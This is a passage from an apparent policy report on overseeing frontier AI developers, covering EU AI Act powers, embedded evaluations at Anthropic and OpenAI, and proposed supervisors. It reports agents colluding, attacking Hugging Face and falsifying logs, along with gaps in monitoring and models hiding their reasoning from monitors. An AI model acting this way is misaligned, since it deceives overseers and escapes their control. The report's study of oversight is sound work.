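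Article 75a applies to AI systems rather than to models. A system is a product built around a trained model, as ChatGPT is built around OpenAI's GPT models. The AI Office now supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and those that are part of a very large platform or search engine. The amendments did not change Articles 90 to 94 or Article 101.

| | General-purpose models | AI systems under the AI Office | Very large platforms and search engines |
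|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | AI Act, Article 75a | DSA, mainly Article 69 |
| Access for testing | Yes, up to employee level | AI Office can order access and explanations | Commission can require access to and explanations of algorithms |
| Entry to premises | No | Yes, in the EU | Yes |
| Questions to staff | No | Yes, during an inspection | Yes, during an inspection |
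| Maximum fine for refusal | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover |
| Daily penalties to force compliance | Not in Article 101's list | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the daily penalty could be about €2.7 million. It would take more than seven months to reach the €600 million that the same company could owe for denying access to a model. A daily penalty may still work better on a company that is merely slow, because the total grows with each day of delay.

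The Commission's power to enter offices covers AI systems but not models, so it excludes the duties that matter most for severe risks. The requirements to assess systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights all apply to models. The rules for a chatbot as a system mostly concern prohibited uses and telling people that they are dealing with AI. Stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, do not start until December 2027. Officials could therefore enter a developer's Dublin office to investigate how its chatbot labels the images it generates, but not to find out whether the company monitors its agents.

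Officials might come across evidence about a model during such an inspection. Article 75a allows them to use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act. The rules on models are part of that Act, so the AI Office could argue that it may use the evidence. The company could reply that officials have to state the subject and purpose of an inspection and cannot use one investigation as a pretext for another. Officials can also enter only premises in the EU. The largest American developers do most of their training and safety work in the United States, so an office in Dublin may have few of the people or machines an inspector would want to see.

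### What tests of a model cannot verify

Even unlimited access to a model would leave some safety claims unchecked, because tests show that a model has an ability more reliably than they show that it lacks one. If testers get a model to write a working cyberattack, they have proved that it can. If they fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may not have found the right way to ask. Access to the weights helps testers tell which, because they can train the model on similar tasks and try again.

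A clean result is also weak evidence about rare behaviour. By the same arithmetic as for an auditor's sample, 3,000 tasks without a dangerous action would be consistent with a rate of about one in 1,000. At a company whose agents complete a million tasks a day, that rate would mean 1,000 dangerous actions a day. The estimate assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both. A model that recognised a test might behave better than usual, and more tests of the same kind would not correct for that.

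Companies also make claims about things other than the model's behaviour. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify what companies report about matters such as their use of computing power and their test results.

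Model access would help the Commission check a company's reported test results, since it could run the same test on the same version and compare scores. Access alone would not show whether the company ran the test before the release, or whether it ran the test several times and reported only the best score. To establish either, the Commission would need dated records and, preferably, access to the people who made them.

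Computing power is harder to verify. Engineers often estimate the number of computing operations used in training by multiplying the number of parameters (the individual weights) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text the model learned from), and then by six. Testers who have the weights can count the parameters, but they cannot work out the number of tokens from them. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, while training it on 20 trillion would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above California's threshold. Officials would have to look at training records or data-centre logs to tell these cases apart.

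Claims about security and monitoring are even harder to check through access to a model. A company may claim that two people must approve any copy of the weights, or that someone always responds to an alarm within an hour. Questioning the model would not reveal whether either claim is true. For instance, the Commission could test how good OpenAI's models are at escaping from a test environment, but it could not learn from those tests how staff had handled the alarm before the Hugging Face attack.

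### Secrecy and cost

The companies have been polite about the new powers in public. OpenAI's Tom Gordon said the company had worked closely with the Commission on the Act, and Google promised to meet all the rules that apply to it, according to Stan. But the EU spent months seeking access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, before Anthropic agreed in June 2026. The delay suggests that the Commission would have struggled to get timely access through goodwill. It does not show how Anthropic would respond now, because the Commission could not yet compel access.

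A developer's strongest objection would be to sharing the model's weights. Anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards, and a competitor could avoid the cost of training its own. Each additional person with access increases the risk of theft, and a regulator that held several companies' weights would be an attractive target for spies.

The implementing regulation answers part of this objection. Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. The Commission must also protect business secrets if a case proceeds. These rules would deter a careless or dishonest expert, but they would not stop a capable hacker. Testing on the company's own machines would be safer because the weights would stay there. The regulation allows this but does not require it, and the Commission could remove much of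 the worry by making it the normal practice.

Cost is a weaker objection for a large developer. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the provider to pay for the Commission's experts, whereas a British bank must pay for the experts in a section 166 review. The provider does have to supply engineers and computing time, and a demanding evaluation could take machines away from paying customers. However, the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and the provider can ask for a longer deadline if it gives good reasons. A small company might still struggle to supply the staff and computing time, although few small companies train models with systemic risk.

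Neither text requires the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. Officials could therefore find that a company's safety report understated a model's dangers and negotiate improvements with the company without telling the public.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU.

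Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers, including some with the most advanced models, about security, independent outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. In October, however, Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mätzler's account may explain the difference. He writes that providers of general-purpose models received a common request, and those whose models pose systemic risk had to answer additional questions. The Commission has not named the companies, and a request does not mean it suspects a breach.

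According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title is confusing because under Article 75a a company does not have to answer a "simple request" about an AI system. For models, Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from binding ones, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any Article 91 request. Mondaq also treats the August requests as binding. A provider that did not answer because of the title would be taking a considerable risk.

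In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents. According to Uuk, who cites the news site Rapporteur, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents overlaps with what California says it could not get OpenAI to answer in full. The replies have not become public.

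As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or a fine. Four months is not long for a regulator to build a case. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers over large platforms under the DSA, and later against several other companies, but fined nobody in the first year. The DSA team also had more staff and years of experience from competition cases. The unit that oversees the most capable AI models is small, and the research group Pour Demain has recommended that the EU employ at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

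The AI Office says it wants a "constructive dialogue" with providers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident.

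American pressure may make the Commission more cautious. After it fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. The Commission can choose whether to impose its penalties, unlike the SEC under the law on Chinese listings, so a developer and its government have a reason to try to dissuade it.

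## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The European Commission can demand a model's weights, but it has no clear right to question the engineers who monitor what that model does inside the company. In 2026, a few private researchers questioned such engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI at the companies' invitation. No law requires developers to host these embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators have access similar to an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents.

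Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for signs that they are working against their developers. It was already trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain from the argument, but the limits of the Commission's model access support it.

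### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, David Rein of the nonprofit METR spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of the monitoring and security around Anthropic's internal AI agents. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available to answer questions.

Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses. Some agent activity escaped monitoring, and the monitors could fail to flag harmful actions even where they were running. Anthropic fixed one bug within a day. Rein thought the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but was much less likely to catch any particular attack. METR concluded that none of these findings severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6.

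Rein also tested whether Anthropic's models could tell 16 good ideas for subverting the company's controls from 16 bad ones. The best model got 59% right, a score that random guessing would reach about one time in five. A human specialist got about 90% on a sample of 12. The models' weak performance was reassuring in March, but Rein noted that much of his confidence in the monitoring depended on the agents not knowing how it worked.

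*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that METR's published account of the exercise does not mention any test of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm. Anthropic received Rein's 26-page report, and some of his METR colleagues saw a redacted version. In May, METR published more detailed findings in a wider report, which left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

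### Six days at OpenAI

The second assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions they agreed with OpenAI to answer. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the last one, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

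OpenAI had planned for only two days. On the first two visits, the evaluators worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they objected that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader one, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for the analysis.

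The evaluators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test was scored. About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified records of the agents' actions. The falsifications they found were all small, but an inspector can no longer assume that an agent's log is accurate.

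The evaluators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The evaluators could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but could not search it themselves, and they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant agent activity. The material was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which sometimes made mistakes.

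The agreed scope was a bigger limitation. The formal period began on 26 June, earlier than press accounts had suggested, so it included the alarm of 27 June. But nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, and the scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the evaluators were not asked to find out why staff had let the test continue. They also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. The Decoder reported that METR itself had called for investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents.

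OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR stated that, apart from the redactions noted in its report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. METR stood by its conclusions, but an inspector with a legal right of entry would have had less reason for this worry.

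### Seven choices in designing an assessment

Charnock and colleagues published their paper in September 2026, after both assessments. It sets out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator need to settle, and recommends an answer to each.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Any part of the developer's work | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what agents can do, and model alignment |
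| How should they gather evidence? | From systems, staff and documents | From all three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long should they stay? | A fixed period, as long as the work takes, or continuously | Continuously |
| When should they come? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous access, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
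| What terms should apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all of these in advance |
| What should they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who should hear of serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board; later, a government body if the others fail to act |

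Alignment here means whether a model pursues the goals its developer intends. Charnock and colleagues give a real example of a monitoring claim that closely resembles the invented 99% claim. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic goes unmonitored, yet its monitors for models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

The argument for continuous access is that developers keep changing their models, tools and monitors, so a three-week review soon goes out of date. Evaluators who stay can also check whether a fix worked. They may grow too close to the people they assess, so the paper suggests that colleagues based elsewhere periodically review their findings. Continuous access also does not guarantee action, as the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank showed.

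The paper proposes that developers grant any relevant access request by default and give the evaluator a specific reason for each refusal. Developers could redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. Evaluators would have the final say over the text and would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepted, its deadline for carrying them out, and its reasons for rejecting the rest.

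These terms would be much better than those of the August investigation. The paper also discusses an "exit clause", which would let a developer stop publication of the findings as long as the public learned that the review had taken place. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but bad findings would be the least likely to be published. The paper's final recommendations do not include the clause.

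The paper is less ambitious about unannounced visits, which are standard in food safety and nuclear safeguards. It describes them as costly and hard to organise, and predicts that developers will be less willing to accept them. That is probably right for a voluntary scheme. But continuous access would provide much of the same benefit only if evaluators could look at any relevant system without arranging it in advance.

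### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk assessors. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support, though this does not commit either company to giving evaluators access.

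Anthropic and OpenAI were then among six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Under either description, a company could keep the pledge by having an ordinary audit, without giving anyone employee-like access. The Accord is voluntary, and no one can enforce it in court.

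### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give six METR staff employee-like access. They have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

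Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic is setting up two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Under those terms, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

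A Reuters story carried by CNA reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as talks over the terms went on.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, the day California sued it. The lawsuit cannot have been the cause, since the agreements took time to negotiate and one partner, the research group Transluce, had announced its own three days earlier. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

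- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as "scoped".
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work. The two also have a preliminary agreement for METR to assess OpenAI's monitoring.
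- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

These evaluators are capable and are examining serious subjects, but they have much less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety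 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything of substance with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved for such conversations. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Given these terms, a prudent engineer who knew that staff had ignored an alarm might well decide not to tell Apollo.

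OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because the information is unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The distinction is reasonable, but an outsider would find it hard to check because information about a weak safeguard is often both embarrassing and a security risk.

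### What the contracts can and cannot secure

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but a bank legally cannot choose its examiner, put a subject off limits or ask the examiner to leave. A developer can refuse to host evaluators, or choose whom to invite and negotiate what they may see.

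A signed contract gives an evaluator some protection. If Anthropic tried to block a METR report that the contract allowed, METR could sue. But if a company breached its contract by ending an assessment early, a court would be more likely to award the evaluator money than to order the company to let it back in. Once a contract expires, the company can decline to renew it. Neither the public nor officials have any rights under the contract.

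A chief executive's promise to the public is even weaker, because it is not normally a contract. A regulator might argue that a company misled its customers by breaking the promise, but the regulator would have to show that the case falls under consumer law. California's SB 53 offers a better way to enforce such a commitment. If Anthropic wrote METR's access into its safety framework and then withdrew that access without first changing the framework, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty.

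The contracts also cannot guarantee secrecy. Charnock and colleagues warn that a court or regulator may compel disclosure of an evaluator's records, and cite a case in which a US court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a security breach. An attorney general investigating Anthropic's monitoring could try to subpoena Rein's 26-page report. Embedded assessments could thus help investigators considerably by creating such records, but the risk of a subpoena also gives a cautious company a reason to keep evaluators out or limit their questions.

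### Government testers who also need permission

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are public bodies, but they also test frontier models by agreement. The American body, then under an earlier name, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major models before and after release. Unlike the European Commission, neither institute can order a developer to hand over a model or fine it for refusing.

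Their tests can still produce results that matter to a regulator. Charnock and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the UK institute on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Astra was much better than an earlier model at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, and better at controlling the reasoning it did write. This suggests monitors that read a model's reasoning may become less reliable. But finding out whether OpenAI has adapted its monitoring would require access to its systems and staff. METR and Apollo are more likely to get that access than either government.

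Government testers have some advantages over private ones. They can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and they do not rely on developers for income. But they still need developers to give them access, so they have some of the same reasons as private testers to stay on good terms with developers. Their work also depends on the government's priorities. In 2025, for example, the US government changed its institute's name and mission without needing a new law.

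### Consent and compulsion

Voluntary access has already taken outsiders further inside frontier developers than any regulator is known to have gone, which is the best argument for it. It can also be fast. METR and OpenAI agreed on terms on 29 July, 16 days after the period under investigation ended. The evaluators arrived that evening and published their report within a month. California, by contrast, said its subpoena had produced little of substance after more than six weeks.

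Employees may also speak more freely to fellow researchers than to officials who could punish their employer. METR described OpenAI's researchers as forthcoming and got a much better set of transcripts by asking for one. Germany's accounting panel, FREP, defended its consensual approach with the same argument, though the Wirecard case showed how a dishonest company can exploit it.

Legislatures can also learn from voluntary assessments what evaluators need. Nobody had tried such an assessment at a frontier developer before March 2026, so anyone writing detailed rules before then would have had to guess. A legislature could now require, for example, that a company preserve any model involved in a serious incident in a form investigators can test.

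None of this helps when a company refuses to take part. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a voluntary system can expose cooperative developers to legal and reputational risks while shielding those that stay out, and that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results. Public pressure can counteract these incentives for a time, as it seems to have done after the Hugging Face attack, but it will be weakest when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

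A company that agrees to an outside evaluation can still exclude the most awkward question from the agreement. METR's August investigation did not cover any wider pattern of incidents. According to California, OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control emerged only in the state's own investigation.

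## Proposals for government supervisors of AI developers

METR's staff work inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. Some researchers want the law to give public officials similar access, along with the power to act on what they find. Peter Wills has set out one of the most detailed plans. In the United States, such a plan would need an act of Congress, and the Constitution would limit what officials could do without a judge's approval.

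### How Wills's supervisor would work

Wills proposes a statute that would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. SB 53 lets a developer train any model but requires it to give the state certain documents. Under Wills's proposal, a developer that refused its supervisors access could lose its permission to train, which would cost it far more than a $1 million fine.

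The government would have to know who was training large models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that companies notify the government before each frontier training run and that auditors receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres are used. One technique he describes is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip answers late, it may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. Belfield would also let governments deny advanced chips to companies that refused oversight.

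A supervised developer would send in regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors could then ask for more. For example, if a developer reported that monitoring covered 99% of its internal agents' actions, supervisors could ask which machines accounted for the other 1%, read the record of alarms, and attend the meeting where managers discussed those alarms.

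Supervisors would also have discretion over what to do next. Wills expects them to start modestly by passing good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a model's release or require changes to the model, and in extreme cases revoke the developer's licence.

These powers would extend to unreleased models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than their public products. Customers, journalists and competitors can notice when a public model misbehaves, but they don't see the internal ones.

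*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, describes supervisors' daily work. They would spend most of their time reading frequent reports and talking to staff, and would occasionally examine one subject in depth, for example by trying to repeat a surprising safety test. They would mainly judge how well the company managed its risks, and would look at the underlying data when its account seemed inadequate. They would not necessarily need to be based at the company, since UK bank regulators, for instance, tend not to station staff permanently at the banks they supervise.

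Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, has proposed that AI developers face a version of the annual stress test in which large US banks must show that they could survive a severe recession. A developer would have to show, in a scenario it had not seen before, that its staff could override or shut down an AI system that had taken control of a power grid or payment network.

### Why Wills prefers supervision to fixed rules

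In his longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills recommends supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision has a real chance of success. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules, companies know more about it than governments do, and many of the worst risks are still speculative. Supervisors could build expertise and watch for warning signs before anyone imposed expensive restrictions.

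A rule requiring developers to monitor the written reasoning of their internal agents would have seemed sensible until models such as GPT-6 Astra became better at completing tasks without writing their reasoning down. A company could then comply fully with the rule even though the monitoring now detected little. Legislators might need a year or more to amend the rule, whereas a supervisor could ask the company the following week what else it was doing to detect dangerous actions.

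Fixed reporting requirements are also easier to game, because a company that knows every question in advance can arrange its records to give good answers. Officials can make this harder by asking unexpected questions, but they still depend on the company to find and organise much of the evidence. Banks forbid staff to discuss business on personal messaging accounts so that supervisors can read their communications, but staff can still talk in person without leaving a record.

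The main drawback of discretion is that a company may not know what it has to do to comply. With a fixed rule, it can read the text and a court can decide whether it has complied. Wills acknowledges this problem and the danger that overzealous supervisors could hold back useful products. The case for broad discretion is much stronger for gathering information than for imposing penalties. A legislature could let supervisors ask almost anything about severe risks but allow them to stop a release only on grounds listed in the statute. They would need some power of that kind, since companies might otherwise ignore their concerns.

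In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) is more doubtful about this whole approach. He argues that governments can feasibly regulate how people use AI within a country, but that structural constraints weaken traditional regulation of increasingly capable AI at the global frontier. Although a US supervisor could not inspect a laboratory in Beijing, it could still find out whether one in San Francisco was monitoring its agents, which is useful whatever happens in China.

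### Finding supervisors and keeping them independent

Two Wharton School professors, apparently Kevin Werbach and Peter Conti-Brown, have also proposed a supervisor modelled on bank regulators and funded by industry fees. The Senate would confirm its leaders, the president could remove them, and its expert staff would have some protection from day-to-day political pressure. The professors argue that frontier developers, like banks, are too complex for legislated rules alone and change too quickly for one-time approval.

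*Experts Everywhere* (2026), a hostile post on the blog A Plebe's Site, quotes their article and replies that examiners missed the basic errors behind several recent bank failures. It also doubts that government can keep AI companies' secrets. The first objection is only partly right, since examiners at Silicon Valley Bank had found serious weaknesses but were slow to act. That still reflects poorly on bank supervision, but more technical expertise alone would not have solved the problem.

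An AI supervisor would need a lot of expertise. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* counts three to six US companies at the frontier, so teams of the same size would need 45 to 120 people in total. If each person cost $500,000 a year, including overheads, a team of 20 would cost about $10 million a year. A large developer could easily pay that through fees. Recruiting the staff would be harder, because they could earn more at the companies they supervised. Wills hopes that some would accept lower pay for the chance to serve the public and make important decisions. Congress could also let the supervisor set its own salaries, as US bank regulators do.

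The prospect of a better-paid job at a developer could also make supervisors lenient, and so could spending every day with its engineers. In a passage quoted in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, Wills lists several safeguards:

- moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years;
- making them wait several years before they can work for a company they supervised;
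- doing more of the work away from the company's offices;
- examining the same subject at several companies at once;
- having other organisations review the supervisors' work, or dividing supervision among several agencies;
- hiring people with different views and giving someone the job of arguing against the prevailing one.

Hughes would rotate senior examiners every three years because AI changes so quickly, but each new examiner would need time to learn how a company's systems work. The waiting period also makes recruitment harder, because an AI specialist who has supervised three frontier developers might be unable to work for most of the field, whereas a bank examiner who cannot join one bank can apply to hundreds of others. The supervisor could offset this by continuing to pay former staff during the waiting period. Comparing companies is probably the easiest safeguard, because officials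 can spot one developer's lax monitoring by asking its competitors the same questions.

Political misuse is a more serious danger than leniency, at least where the president can remove the supervisor's leaders. A president could ask them to delay a model from a company that had criticised him, and the public might never learn why, because supervision is usually confidential. Protecting the expert staff would not help if their leaders could overrule them. A statute could require written reasons for any order to delay or withdraw a model, limit such orders to specified severe risks, and give the company a quick appeal to a court. Dividing supervision among several agencies would help only if they did not all answer to the same president.

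### Access to weights and the cost to smaller firms

Supervisors, like the European Commission, could reduce the risk of theft by examining model weights on the company's own machines. They would not need the weights to answer questions about monitoring or staffing, but their notes on gaps in a developer's monitoring would still need protection.

Small companies could struggle to answer constant questions from officials, but they need not be supervised. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that frontier AI statutes cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Belfield would use a computing threshold that rises over time, and expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what it costs to develop a frontier model. As training becomes cheaper, more companies may be able to build dangerous models, and fully supervising all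 of them would become impractical. Lighter requirements for smaller developers would then make sense, though they would give officials less warning about those companies.

### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. The bill would set up a programme at the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI systems for risks including scheming (secretly working against the developer's aims) and loss of control. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

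The bill would give officials better evidence than either SB 53 or the Illinois audits. However, Kwon and Casper point out that its penalties apply only when a company releases a system to outsiders. A developer could use a dangerous model internally for years without risking a fine. Officials would also need to know which companies to ask, and they would have little sign that a model exists if it never leaves the company. Wills's prohibition on unsupervised training avoids both problems because it applies before there is anything to release.

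The AI Kill Switch Act would give officials more power to act but, according to published accounts, less power to investigate. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) announced the bill on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. All three serve the president, so the consultation would be weak protection against political misuse.

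Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would cover a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and it earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. This would exempt small firms, but also a well-funded laboratory with no product on sale. Companies would have 15 days to report covered incidents. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A system just meeting the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day, so defying an order would make no commercial sense. For a system earning $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, the fine would take a little over a third of revenue.

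The bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, because it covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and systems that the company offers to others. The attack began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Officials who had to wait for an incident report might therefore never have received one, and none of the provisions that Broadband Breakfast describes would let them enter the company to inspect it themselves.

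A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have private bodies examine developers. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), companies would publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. The government would license these organisations and could revoke their licences for poor work, much as California's experts have recommended for their own state. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this kind of verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new requirements on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, although its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed in November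 to keep state laws that offered more protection.

None of the three bills has become law, and any that does not pass before the session ends on 3 January 2027 will need to be reintroduced. In late November the Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it this session. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had been hoping for a committee hearing in November. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

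### Supervision by the industry or by contract

Some in the industry would prefer a body closer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees US brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. Thomas (2026) proposed one for AI in April. Google adopted the structure in its plan in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted such a body running by the end of the year. It could pay market salaries and might start work sooner than a new agency. But FINRA oversees thousands of firms, none of which pays most of its costs, while a frontier AI body might depend on half a dozen for funding. It would need strong government supervision to avoid becoming a more expensive form of self-assessment.

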